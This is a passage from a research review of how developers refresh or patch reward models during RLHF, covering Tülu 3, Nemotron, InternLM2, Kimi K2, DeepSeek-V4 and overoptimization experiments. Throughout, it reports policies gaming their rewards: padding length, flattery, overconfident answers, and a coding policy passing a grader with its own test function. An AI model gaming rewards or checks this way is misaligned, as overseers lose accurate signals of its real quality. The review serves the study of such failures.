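In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a later Nvidia paper, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the Nemotron-4 reward model's judgments as ground truth. They used it both to label the training pairs for Llama 3 policies of 8 and 70 billion parameters and to score the results. In this setup, well-tuned DPO and RPO performed about equally. The 8-billion-parameter policies beat their starting point 70.5% of the time after DPO and 69.1% after RPO, with overlapping margins of error. This makes it more likely that data or tuning, rather than the switch to RPO, produced much of Nemotron's improvement after DPO.

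They also found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much during training that they were almost uninformative, even as the judge's scores rose steadily. Nemotron's drop from 8.31 to 8.22 is therefore weak evidence either way.

Results kept improving over three iterations of training. On prompts unlike those in training, the best 70-billion-parameter policy won 85.5% of comparisons with the starting model after one iteration and 93.8% after three. In the offline version, each iteration used new responses from the latest policy, scored by the same judge. This response refresh worked well, but the same judge was used for both training and evaluation, so overoptimization was impossible by definition. The experiment therefore supports repeated training only for developers whose judge is already accurate.

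Sun and colleagues then removed that advantage by training a new reward model on the labeled pairs and running online reinforcement learning against it. They used the Nemotron-4 model only to measure the outcome.

| 70-billion-parameter policy | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO on the judge's labels | 81.7% |
| Online RPO against the judge itself | 85.7% |
| Online RPO against a reward model learned from the labels | 52.9% |

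The learned reward model's score kept rising during training while the true judge's score fell. Using a reward model trained only once, on responses from the starting policy, therefore lost almost the entire benefit of online training. Sun and colleagues concluded that naive reward model training is probably insufficient and left better methods to future work. They did not try the obvious remedy of having the judge label the new policy's responses and retraining the learned model on them. They recommend that developers with enough human labelers build a new preference dataset in each iteration, as Meta did for Llama 3, and train on it offline.

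The comparison also helps explain why DPO appealed to developers. DPO used the same labels as the learned reward model and did far better, and it had no separate reward model to exploit.

### Tülu 3's single preference round

Ai2 made the same choice. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, one round of DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. To build the preference pairs, they sampled four responses to each prompt from a pool of models, and GPT-4o, rather than people, rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and they drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

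Some of the responses came from Tülu's own fine-tuned model, the policy that DPO was about to train. Tülu 3 tested whether this mattered by building three datasets from the same prompts: one with responses only from other models, one in which every pair included a response from Tülu's model, and one that mixed the two. Including Tülu's own responses improved the average score.

That supports one part of the argument for refresh, that it helps to learn about what the current policy writes. But GPT-4o judged all three datasets, so the judge did not improve. The dedicated on-policy portion of the final mix has only 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the 271,409 used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

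The choice of judge made little difference. When the researchers labeled the same 10,000 prompts with five different judges, the average scores of the policies trained on those labels ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. For comparison, changing the random seed in supervised fine-tuning moved the 70-billion-parameter model's average by up to 2.6 points. One round of DPO may not optimize hard enough for differences between competent judges to show.

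The effects of each stage on the 8-billion-parameter model were uneven:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of development tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a model) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

DPO nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score but lowered the safety score by six points. Harmlessness was not among the four qualities GPT-4o had rated, so this may be another case of a policy improving on what its judge measured at the expense of something else. A second round with the same four ratings could have made this trade-off worse.

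Lambert and colleagues did try methods that would have led to more rounds. One was rejection sampling, which they describe as a cycle to repeat until performance stops improving. It gave minimal gains for the compute it used, and publicly available judges were unreliable at picking the best response. They also tried online DPO, in which the policy generates pairs of responses during training and a reward model picks the better one. For math, they first trained that reward model further on pairs that included responses from Tülu's fine-tuned model.

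This was the closest Tülu 3 came to refreshing a reward model. It produced little or no gain on GSM8K and a decline on MATH, a harder benchmark. But this is weak evidence against refreshing, because the reward model was trained further only once, before the run, on responses from an earlier policy than the one it was then used to train. The researchers also didn't compare it with the original reward model on the same math task, and they stopped exploring the method early.

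### PPO, verifiable rewards and overoptimization

Tülu 3's comparison of PPO with DPO was another chance to test refreshing the reward model. The researchers trained a reward model on one of their DPO datasets and ran PPO against it with the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing.

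Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the reward model for this test only once and did not try to tune it. PPO exploits reward model errors most readily, so it also could gain the most from new labels. The result shows that PPO wasn't worth its cost with a fixed, untuned reward model. They add that repeating reward model training and PPO costs more than repeating DPO, which is a practical reason few open projects have tried it.

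Tülu 3 used PPO in its last stage, with a program instead of a reward model scoring the answers. The policy received 10 points if the program found its answer correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were math problems and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, trained only on math at this stage and improved from 59.9 to 67.3 on MATH.

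One experiment added a reward model's score to the verifiable reward on GSM8K problems. The policy did worse than with the verifiable reward alone, and its average across all tests became noisier. A likely reason is that once the policy usually gets a problem right, nearly all its samples earn the same 10 points. Most of the remaining difference between them then comes from the reward model's score, so training shifts toward whatever raises that score. The researchers titled this finding "Do Not Use the Scores from RM". But the reward model had been trained on a general chat dataset, not on the policy's math solutions, and one trained on those solutions might have done less harm.

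The reward model's scores were not useful, but the final recipe still used a trained reward model to initialize PPO's value model, which estimates partway through a response how much reward it will earn. Starting the value model from a reward model worked best.

Verifiable rewards did not eliminate overoptimization. When the researchers lowered the KL penalty, the policy moved farther from its starting point and its average score usually fell. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K or 84.8% on IFEval, each higher than the final model's score on that benchmark, but got worse on other tests. With instruction-following prompts, the runs that moved farthest also produced visibly distorted outputs. The researchers controlled this through early stopping, which doesn't change the reward. They tested checkpoints regularly and chose a good one.

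Here the reward was accurate but narrow. The training constraints came from the same 25 types as IFEval's. Ai2 wrote a second test with 52 new constraints, and the final 8-billion-parameter model followed 24.3% of those prompts, compared with 82.4% on IFEval. The last stage had raised the IFEval score by 1.3 points and the score on the new constraints by 0.4. More preference labels can't repair a reward of this kind, so a developer has to write new checks.

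### The later Nemotron and Olmo models

Nvidia soon moved to online reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues cite Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a version of Meta's chat model that Nvidia trained further, as an example of optimizing for a strong existing reward model. When Lambert and colleagues tested it alongside Meta's original, it scored higher on AlpacaEval (66.1 against 33.4) but lower on the math benchmark GSM8K (84.7 against 93.7) and on safety (69.0 against 76.5). They warn that many low scores in these tests come from formatting errors, so the GSM8K result may overstate the loss in math ability. Still, one would expect this pattern from training hard on a single reward model.

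The next generation relied mainly on verifiable rewards but kept a learned judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on many verifiable tasks at once, then RLHF, then more of the verifiable tasks. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF comes after the verifiable tasks and a separate software engineering stage, and is meant to improve instruction following and the overall quality of interaction.

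*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows Nano's approach to RLHF and describes the judge in more detail. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about the responses before scoring them. Nvidia trained it from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, using HelpSteer3, a successor to the data used to train Nemotron-4's reward model. During RLHF, the judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses would require 28 comparisons.

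Nvidia therefore still trains a judge, but the recipe for Cascade 2 has no step that retrains it on the new policy's responses, and it reuses the RLHF dataset from Nano, a different policy. Where the judge has a known weakness, Nvidia adjusts the reward by formula. It corrects scores for length and gives concise responses a bonus if their quality is high enough, because responses otherwise grew longer rapidly during training. Meta had dealt with Llama 3's emojis similarly, with rules outside the reward model. Such corrections work immediately, but they only address problems that someone has already noticed.

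Nvidia also began training on all tasks simultaneously, which *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports was more stable and less prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) than training on them one after another. Mixing tasks may make any single flaw less useful to exploit, since a trick that raises reward on one task can lower it on others. But RLHF remained a separate stage in both Nano and Super, so this benefit may not extend to the reward model.

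Ai2's Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, kept Tülu 3's order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### What outsiders can rerun

Neither Nemotron-4 nor Tülu 3 retrained its reward model between rounds, so neither can show what refreshing one achieves. But outsiders can test this with what the projects released. For Tülu 3, Ai2 published the preference data, the training code, a reward model, and the checkpoints from before and after DPO. Anyone can train a policy against the released reward model, sample its responses, have a judge label them, and retrain the reward model on those labels.

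A convincing experiment would need three arms. The first would keep the original reward model. The second would retrain it with extra labels on the old policy's responses, and the third with the same number of labels on the new policy's responses. If the third arm beat the second, the gain would come from fresher responses and not from more data. Meta's results don't separate these two effects because its batches were also growing.

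The experiment would need modest compute by industry standards. Ai2's 8-billion-parameter reward model took nine hours to train on eight GPUs, and its PPO comparison took 28 hours on two machines. If each machine had eight GPUs, three arms would use about 1,560 GPU-hours, roughly half of what Ai2 used for the final reinforcement learning run of its 70-billion-parameter model. The labels could come from the open Llama 3.1 405B instead of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw. In Ai2's comparison of judges, the two produced policies that scored within 0.1 points of each other on average. However, the experiment would measure agreement with a model judge. Testing whether refreshing keeps a reward model in line with people's preferences would still require paying people for new labels.

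Nemotron-4 is harder to rerun. Nvidia released the base model, the final policy, the reward model and the human labels, but its list of released models doesn't include the checkpoints between RPO iterations. Few groups could afford to train a 340-billion-parameter policy again. Researchers can still test the released reward model on the final policy by having people compare the policy's responses and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for Llama 3, because Meta didn't release the reward models from its six rounds.

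## When is a reward model changed because an exploit was found, or updated continuously?

Anthropic and Meta retrained their reward models on a schedule, whether or not anyone had found a particular fault in them. Several Chinese developers have reported other arrangements. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from a team led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes researchers quickly repairing the reward model once they notice the policy exploiting it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes watching for one known exploit, excessive length, and correcting the reward model during training. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) and the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) judge their own outputs, and their developers train this ability alongside the rest of the model.

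Updating a reward model continuously, or when an exploit is found, can fix problems sooner than a weekly refresh and with fewer human labels. However, a developer can fix only the exploits it has noticed, and a judge that learns alongside the policy may pick up the policy's mistakes. None of the four developers reports comparing a judge's accuracy before and after an update.

| Model | What prompts an update | New data | What happens to the policy |
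|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | Researchers notice an exploit after a round of PPO | 20 to 100 comparisons per exploit | A new round of PPO begins |
| MiniMax-M1 | Responses get longer without getting better | Not stated | Training apparently continues |
| Kimi K2 | Nothing; updates are continuous | Responses to checkable prompts, amount not stated | Training continues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Nothing; one network learns to write and to judge | Rubric-guided data and a "minimal" set of human annotations | Training continues |

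### InternLM2's patches

The InternLM2 researchers trained one reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs and ran three rounds of RLHF, keeping the reward model fixed during PPO. As PPO pushed the policy toward high-scoring responses, exploits became easier to spot. After each round, the researchers used what they call the fast path: for each exploit they had found, they built preference pairs that illustrated it, using responses from early and late in that round's PPO run. They write that adding 20 to 100 such pairs to the training data largely stopped the reward model from rewarding the exploit. As in the worked example of long and short answers, pairing an early response with a late one gives the reward model the contrast it needs.

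Fifty pairs are only 0.002% of 2.4 million, so it is surprising that they could matter. Part of the explanation may be the loss, which gives pairs that the reward model already orders correctly even less weight than usual:

loss = −(1 − 2 · max(0, P − 0.5))² · log P

Here P is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice. When P is below 0.5, the first factor is 1, which leaves the ordinary pairwise loss. When P is 0.9, the factor is 0.04. The gradient on the gap between the two scores is about 78 times as large for a pair the model gets wrong with 90% confidence as for a pair it gets right with 90% confidence, compared with 9 times as large under the ordinary loss.

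Even so, 50 patches would influence the reward model only as much as about 3,900 well-ordered pairs. A more important reason is probably that the older data contained hardly any examples of the exploit, so few old pairs counteracted the patches. If so, a stock phrase that the reward model scores too highly should be easy to patch, while padding should be harder because the longer answer really was better in many of the old comparisons.

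A patch this small could also make the reward model penalize more than the exploit. Suppose the policy has learned to open every answer with a long bulleted summary. If all 50 rejected responses contain bullets, the reward model may start to penalize bulleted lists in general. The researchers don't mention a check for such side effects in their description of the fast path.

For broader improvement, the researchers relied on a slow process that resembles Meta's scheduled refresh. Professional annotators compared responses from the supervised model and from early and late PPO policies. But annotation took so long that the researchers used only the human labels they had when an experiment started, which might not include any on the current round's policies. They could therefore correct the reward model quickly for a new exploit only if one of them had spotted it.

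Frequent updates also create a practical problem, because each new reward model can score responses on a different scale. The researchers added a penalty, −[log(x + 5) + log(5 − x)], which rises steeply as a score x approaches 5 or −5. This kept every version's scores in the same range, so the researchers could reuse their PPO settings.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes the patches but doesn't report how often a policy used an exploit before and after one. The researchers credit online RLHF with part of the stability of their PPO training, but they also released the checkpoints that did best on validation data, which could have avoided late exploitation without any patches. Their exam benchmarks don't help much either, because a policy can learn to flatter without losing knowledge. The 20-billion-parameter chat model scored 66.5 on MMLU both before and after RLHF, which suggests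 only that it kept its knowledge.

### MiniMax-M1's length alarm

MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Rules and tests scored its math and coding, and a generative reward model scored another 25,000 general samples. When a question had a known answer that could be worded in many ways, the reward model compared the policy's answer with the known one on a five-grade scale. For open-ended prompts, it gave a reward of −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether it rated the response worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer.

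MiniMax found that its judges preferred longer outputs, even when a concise one might have been better. It first tried to fix this before reinforcement learning began, by giving them more varied training data, adding adversarial examples and refining their architecture. These measures frequently failed to prevent length bias during training. This fits the argument for updating the reward model as training proceeds, though MiniMax gives no figures.

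MiniMax monitored response length throughout training and recalibrated the judge immediately if responses grew disproportionately long without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't give the threshold for recalibration, how often it occurred, or how much longer responses had become. Immediate recalibration suggests that the run continued instead of starting over, but MiniMax doesn't confirm this.

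Length is hard to monitor in a reasoning model because some growth is desirable. MiniMax later raised M1's output limit in steps from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. To tell useful growth from padding, a developer needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a known answer. But for an essay, the most readily available measure is the judge's own score, and a judge biased toward length will score longer essays higher.

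MiniMax's "recalibration" could mean retraining the judge on new comparisons of the policy's responses, which would be reward model refresh. It could also mean rewriting the judge's prompt, or adjusting scores with a formula, as Nvidia did for length in a later Nemotron model.

Correcting length bias by formula can reduce it across a whole dataset but worsen it among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n sampling chooses between. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests a correction that estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the trend. Across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlation became stronger than before the correction on three of four leading reward models, with shorter answers now tending to score higher. On GSM8K, the within-prompt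 correlation became stronger on all four models, with longer answers tending to score higher.

One possible reason is that some prompts call for longer answers. A trend fitted across prompts mixes this legitimate difference with the judge's bias, so subtracting the trend can overcorrect. The researchers didn't tune the correction for each reward model, and tuning might have helped. Still, a developer that monitored only the overall correlation would have concluded that the problem was gone.

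MiniMax also shaped, clipped and normalized the rewards so that extreme scores had less influence on the policy. This usefully complements recalibrating for length, because clipping limits what the policy can gain from any flaw that produces extreme scores, including flaws nobody has found.

### Exploits that nobody has noticed

Targeted patches use labels efficiently. If an exploit appears in 1% of the policy's responses, about 2% of random pairs will contain it, so a scheduled refresh would need 5,000 comparisons to include 100 that bear on it. The InternLM2 researchers could build those 100 directly, but only because they knew what the exploit was. In a scheduled refresh, the reward model can learn to penalize an exploit that nobody has described, as long as labelers tend to prefer the response without it.

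Patching also tends to leave behind the exploits that are hardest to find. Suppose a reward model has ten obvious flaws and ten subtle ones, and in each round researchers have a 70% chance of catching each obvious flaw and a 5% chance of catching each subtle one. After three rounds, an average of 0.3 obvious flaws and 8.6 subtle ones would remain. The policy's output would look much cleaner and researchers would find few new exploits, but the next policy would still train against a reward model with almost nine flaws.

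*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding example in which the training grader accepted a test function written by the policy, as long as the function ran without an error. After the policy learned this exploit during reinforcement learning, it used it 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in training.

The researchers argue that exploits can emerge during training and remain hard to detect, which may make targeted fixes impractical. They instead used a form of regularization that discourages reward hacking without changing the reward or detecting exploits. It suppressed the hacking and preserved the gain in accuracy. However, they already knew about the grader's flaw, so the experiment can't show how well the method handles subtler exploits.

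Fixing one flaw can also bring back another. *Reward Engine* (2026), which concerns agents that use tools, addresses this with a method from software development. Its researchers test the reward against counterexamples before using it, and accept a repair only if the new version still handles an accumulated set of earlier cases. They then freeze the reward while it is in use. The InternLM2 researchers kept their earlier human comparisons in the reward model's training data, which helps the model retain what it learned from them but doesn't verify that it has.

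### What Kimi K2's critic learned from checkable tasks

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on checkable and open-ended tasks together. Math, logic and coding problems mostly had verifiable rewards. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 wrote several responses, then acted as the critic and compared them in pairs using written rubrics. Moonshot had first trained the critic on open-source and in-house preference data during supervised fine-tuning.

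Moonshot then kept updating the critic throughout reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest responses to checkable prompts. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, this keeps improving the critic's accuracy on the latest policy. Moonshot doesn't specify the training loss, but in a simple version, the policy would write two solutions to a math problem, and a checker would find that one is correct. Training would then make the critic more likely to choose the correct solution when comparing the two. Each such pair would provide a new label on the current policy's output without human labor.

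For checkable tasks, this amounts to updating the reward model continuously. But Moonshot doesn't need a critic for those tasks, because the checker already provides the reward. The updates help only if they also make the critic better at judging essays and reports, for which it gets no new labels.

Some of the improvement probably does carry over. To pick the correct solution, a critic has to follow an argument and notice unsupported steps, which also helps in judging a research report. But verifiable labels can correct only the errors that appear in checkable tasks. Suppose the critic's score is

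score = substance + b · confidence + c · flattery

and that b and c should both be zero. On each pair, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the difference between the two responses in that property. If math solutions never differ in flattery, the gradient for c is zero, and no amount of math will correct it. The policy can then keep earning reward for flattery on open-ended prompts throughout training.

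Solutions differ in confidence, but a critic trained on math may learn to favor confidence where it shouldn't. Suppose 80% of confident math solutions are correct, compared with 40% of hedged ones. If a pair contains one of each and exactly one is correct, the confident solution is correct 86% of the time (0.48 out of 0.56), so the critic would be right to favor it. If the critic also favored confidence on questions with no settled answer, it would reward the policy for overstating its case.

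Moonshot used rules to prevent some reward hacking. Its rubrics forbid responses from opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favor confident, assertive responses even on ambiguous or subjective questions, partly because they discourage disclaimers and hedging. It suggests that later versions may handle uncertainty more carefully. Continuing to update the critic on math wouldn't necessarily reduce this bias, and could increase it.

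Moonshot credits its approach with improvements in creative writing, understanding users' intent and other areas. Its description of the critic doesn't include its accuracy on open-ended responses or a comparison with a fixed critic. In July 2025, the finished model ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes from users who chose between responses without knowing which model wrote them. As with Llama 3's human evaluation, this is evidence against severe overoptimization, but it doesn't show how much the critic's updates contributed.

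### Can a judge and a policy come to share errors?

In V4, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and had the policy network score responses itself, guided by rubrics. It used reinforcement learning to train the network both to judge responses and to write them. DeepSeek writes that this produces "highly robust scoring" with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations. The description of the method in *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give figures for the judge's accuracy or the number of annotations.

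Because the same weights write and judge the responses, every training step can change how the model judges, including steps meant only to improve the writing. A rising reward curve could therefore mean that the responses improved or that the model began giving higher scores for the same quality. Raising all scores equally would do little harm, because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, but errors that favor one response over another do harm.

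A judge can miss a policy's false answers when both make the same errors. Suppose the policy gives a false answer to 10% of factual questions, and a separate judge is also wrong about 10%. If their errors are independent, the judge will accept a false answer on at most about 1% of questions. If the judge and the policy are the same network, the judge could accept nearly all of the false answers. It might even score them above correct ones, and training would then make the policy more likely to repeat them.

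DeepSeek answers that the judge can use the model's own reasoning ability. This may help, because a model can sometimes reflect and catch an error it made while writing. But reasoning doesn't reliably correct a false belief that the model uses as a premise.

Separate networks can still share errors. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), researchers trained an agent together with a critic that wrote feedback for it, and both learned from the same external reward model. They warn that if the reward model is biased, the critic may learn its quirks instead of giving useful feedback, and the agent may inherit the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier found a similar weakness in reward models built on the same pretrained model.

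The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes another safeguard, used in K2's successor. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to reduce reward hacking and overfitting to a single preference signal. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit a loophole in one rubric, but if the same network applies all the rubrics, its systematic errors can affect every score.

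Some researchers also let the rubrics change during training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains the policy and a rubric generator together. Two other methods in the survey alternate between training a rubric generator and training the judge that applies its rubrics. Adaptive rubrics could cover problems that their designers didn't foresee, but they could drift toward criteria that are easy to satisfy.

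A developer needs information from outside both the judge and the policy to correct an error they share. Moonshot got it from checkers, which work only on tasks with definite answers. DeepSeek got it partly from human annotations, but doesn't say whether people kept labeling responses as the policy changed.

DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models for V4. In the last stage, it trained one final model to match the specialists' output distributions on the final model's own responses. This stage has no judge for the final model to exploit, but if a specialist had already learned to exploit its judge, the final model would learn to imitate the resulting behavior.

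## What happens under repeated refresh when the true reward is known?

Collecting human judgments throughout a training run would cost too much, so industry reports can't show exactly when a policy's real quality stopped rising. Researchers instead simulate the labelers with a large reward model and treat its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. A smaller proxy reward model learns from pairs of responses labeled by the large model, and the policy trains against the proxy. Scoring a response with the gold model costs very little, so researchers can track both rewards throughout training and see where they diverge. Sun and colleagues used this design in their experiments with Nvidia's reward model.

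### One reward model, optimized too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or PPO, without ever retraining the proxy.

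Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The gold reward then followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how fast the gains shrink. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, after which the gold reward falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gold reward returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd*. It returns to zero at e·d*, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

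Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula does not hold very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Random error in the proxy can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the score, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high scores then selects partly for noise, and the share of any gain that is real equals

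Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the proxy's error has a variance of 0.5, two-thirds of each extra point of proxy score is a gain in gold reward. Optimizing harder therefore wastes some effort but never lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as the long answers in the worked example. Early in training, the policy can raise its proxy score through changes that also raise the gold reward. As those changes run out, more of the remaining gains come from features that the proxy overrates.

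Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Newer experiments confirm the gap between proxy and gold reward but don't always find that the gold reward collapses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against fixed proxies and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. Yet the gold reward mostly leveled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers credit the KL penalty for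 this, and the gold reward fell further in a run with a weaker penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a steep decline in the policy's gold rating with a judge that reasons before scoring. Between steps 320 and 460, the gold rating fell from 803 to 502, while the rating by the policy's own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. On the usual Elo scale, that fall in gold rating means the later policy would win about 15% of comparisons with the earlier one.

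### A prediction for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what refreshing the reward model would do, but left the test to others. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, distances add up across rounds, and α and β stay the same. The total gold reward is then

k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing therefore adds β·d·log k. The table shows the result as a multiple of the highest gold reward that a single round can reach.

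| Total distance | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of d* | 0.85 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| d*, the peak for one round | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| 2.7 times d* | 0 | 1.88 | 3.77 |

Refreshing the reward model should help more the farther the policy moves. At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same benefit, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

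Holding α and β constant is a strong assumption. It requires every new reward model to work as well for its policy as the first one did for the starting policy, and every policy to have as much room to improve. Ten rounds, each stopped at its peak, would then gain ten times as much as one. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. The formula also predicts no change in the losses that α captures, such as those from random error.

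### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining of the reward model with a known true reward. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback, and treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran each setup with eight random seeds, except one that had four, and measured both gold and proxy rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions.

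They varied three choices that developers face in every round:

| Choice | Options | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling gave the highest gold reward |
| Reward to optimize | Newest reward model, the mean or minimum of all the models' scores, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
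| Policy's starting point | Original supervised model, previous policy, or a blend | The supervised model was the most robust |

With pooled data and a restart from the supervised model, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence under all three ways of combining the data. Pooling's advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

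But the improvements shrank as the gap closed, and for most methods they leveled off after three rounds. This contradicts the assumption that each round works as well as the first. Some overoptimization also remained after four rounds, whichever options the researchers chose. They compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards as well as the average scores. In every round, the difference between the distributions grew again at high divergence, and it grew fastest in the first round.

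Combining reward models helped little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, optimizing the mean or the minimum of their scores worked substantially better and nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round. Both methods require running every reward model during training, so they need more compute with each round.

The choice of starting point mattered most when an early round went wrong. Policies that continued from the previous one overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models kept receiving new labels. Prolonged training had also made their responses less varied, leaving PPO fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending worked better. It sets

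new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous final policy

where the formula applies to the models' weights and η lies between 0 and 1. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover.

Restarting from the supervised model discards such damage along with everything useful the policy has learned. The policy has to start learning again in each round, which limits how much it can improve. Wolf and colleagues expect blending to catch up after more rounds, especially with larger reward models. However, no other starting point did better in the four rounds they ran, so this limit is plausible but they didn't measure it.

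Anthropic's weekly procedure in 2022 matches the most robust combination, since it pooled all the comparisons and retrained both models from scratch. Meta also pooled its comparisons for Llama 2-Chat and restarted from the base model, but it fine-tuned each version on earlier versions' responses.

### Fresh labels or more labels?

Pooling gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons and the first only 1,000, so its advantage could come from the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues' other two options kept the training set the same size in every round and still prevented the collapse seen in the first round. Fresh labels therefore helped even without a larger training set, though the setup that used only the newest labels is the one with four seeds.

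It is less clear how much the freshness of the labels contributed to the best results. A control with 4,000 labels on the supervised model's responses would have shown this, and it might have done well. When Wang and colleagues chose the best of 64 responses, labeling more responses from the starting policies reduced the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward didn't match, from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. But best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy, where old labels are most useful, and those labels may help less after long reinforcement learning.

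A larger experiment from Google DeepMind compares training procedures using the same number of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 simulated choices from a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. One procedure collected every label on the original policy's responses. Another stopped after every 25,600 labels, used all the data so far to train a new reward model and policy from their original starting points, and sampled the next responses from the new policy. The full run allows about eight such rounds.

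With the same number of labels, the periodic procedure reached a much higher win rate than collecting all the labels on the original policy. A third procedure, which updated both models after every 64 labels, also did better than the original-policy procedure. The most efficient version also estimated uncertainty and collected labels on the pairs where uncertainty was highest. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the original-policy procedure with 200,000.

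This is strong evidence that labels on recent responses are more useful than labels on old ones, but weaker evidence about overoptimization. Asghari and colleagues report win rates according to the simulated labeler, but not the proxy's scores, so the gap between the two is unknown. For the original-policy procedure, and apparently in each periodic round, they also kept the checkpoint with the best win rate on a test set, which would hide any later decline.

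### When refreshing isn't enough

Constantly updating the reward model didn't stabilize training by itself. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods "tank" after a certain number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. This fix changes how the policy learns, not the reward model, so at least some of these failures probably had a cause other than outdated labels.

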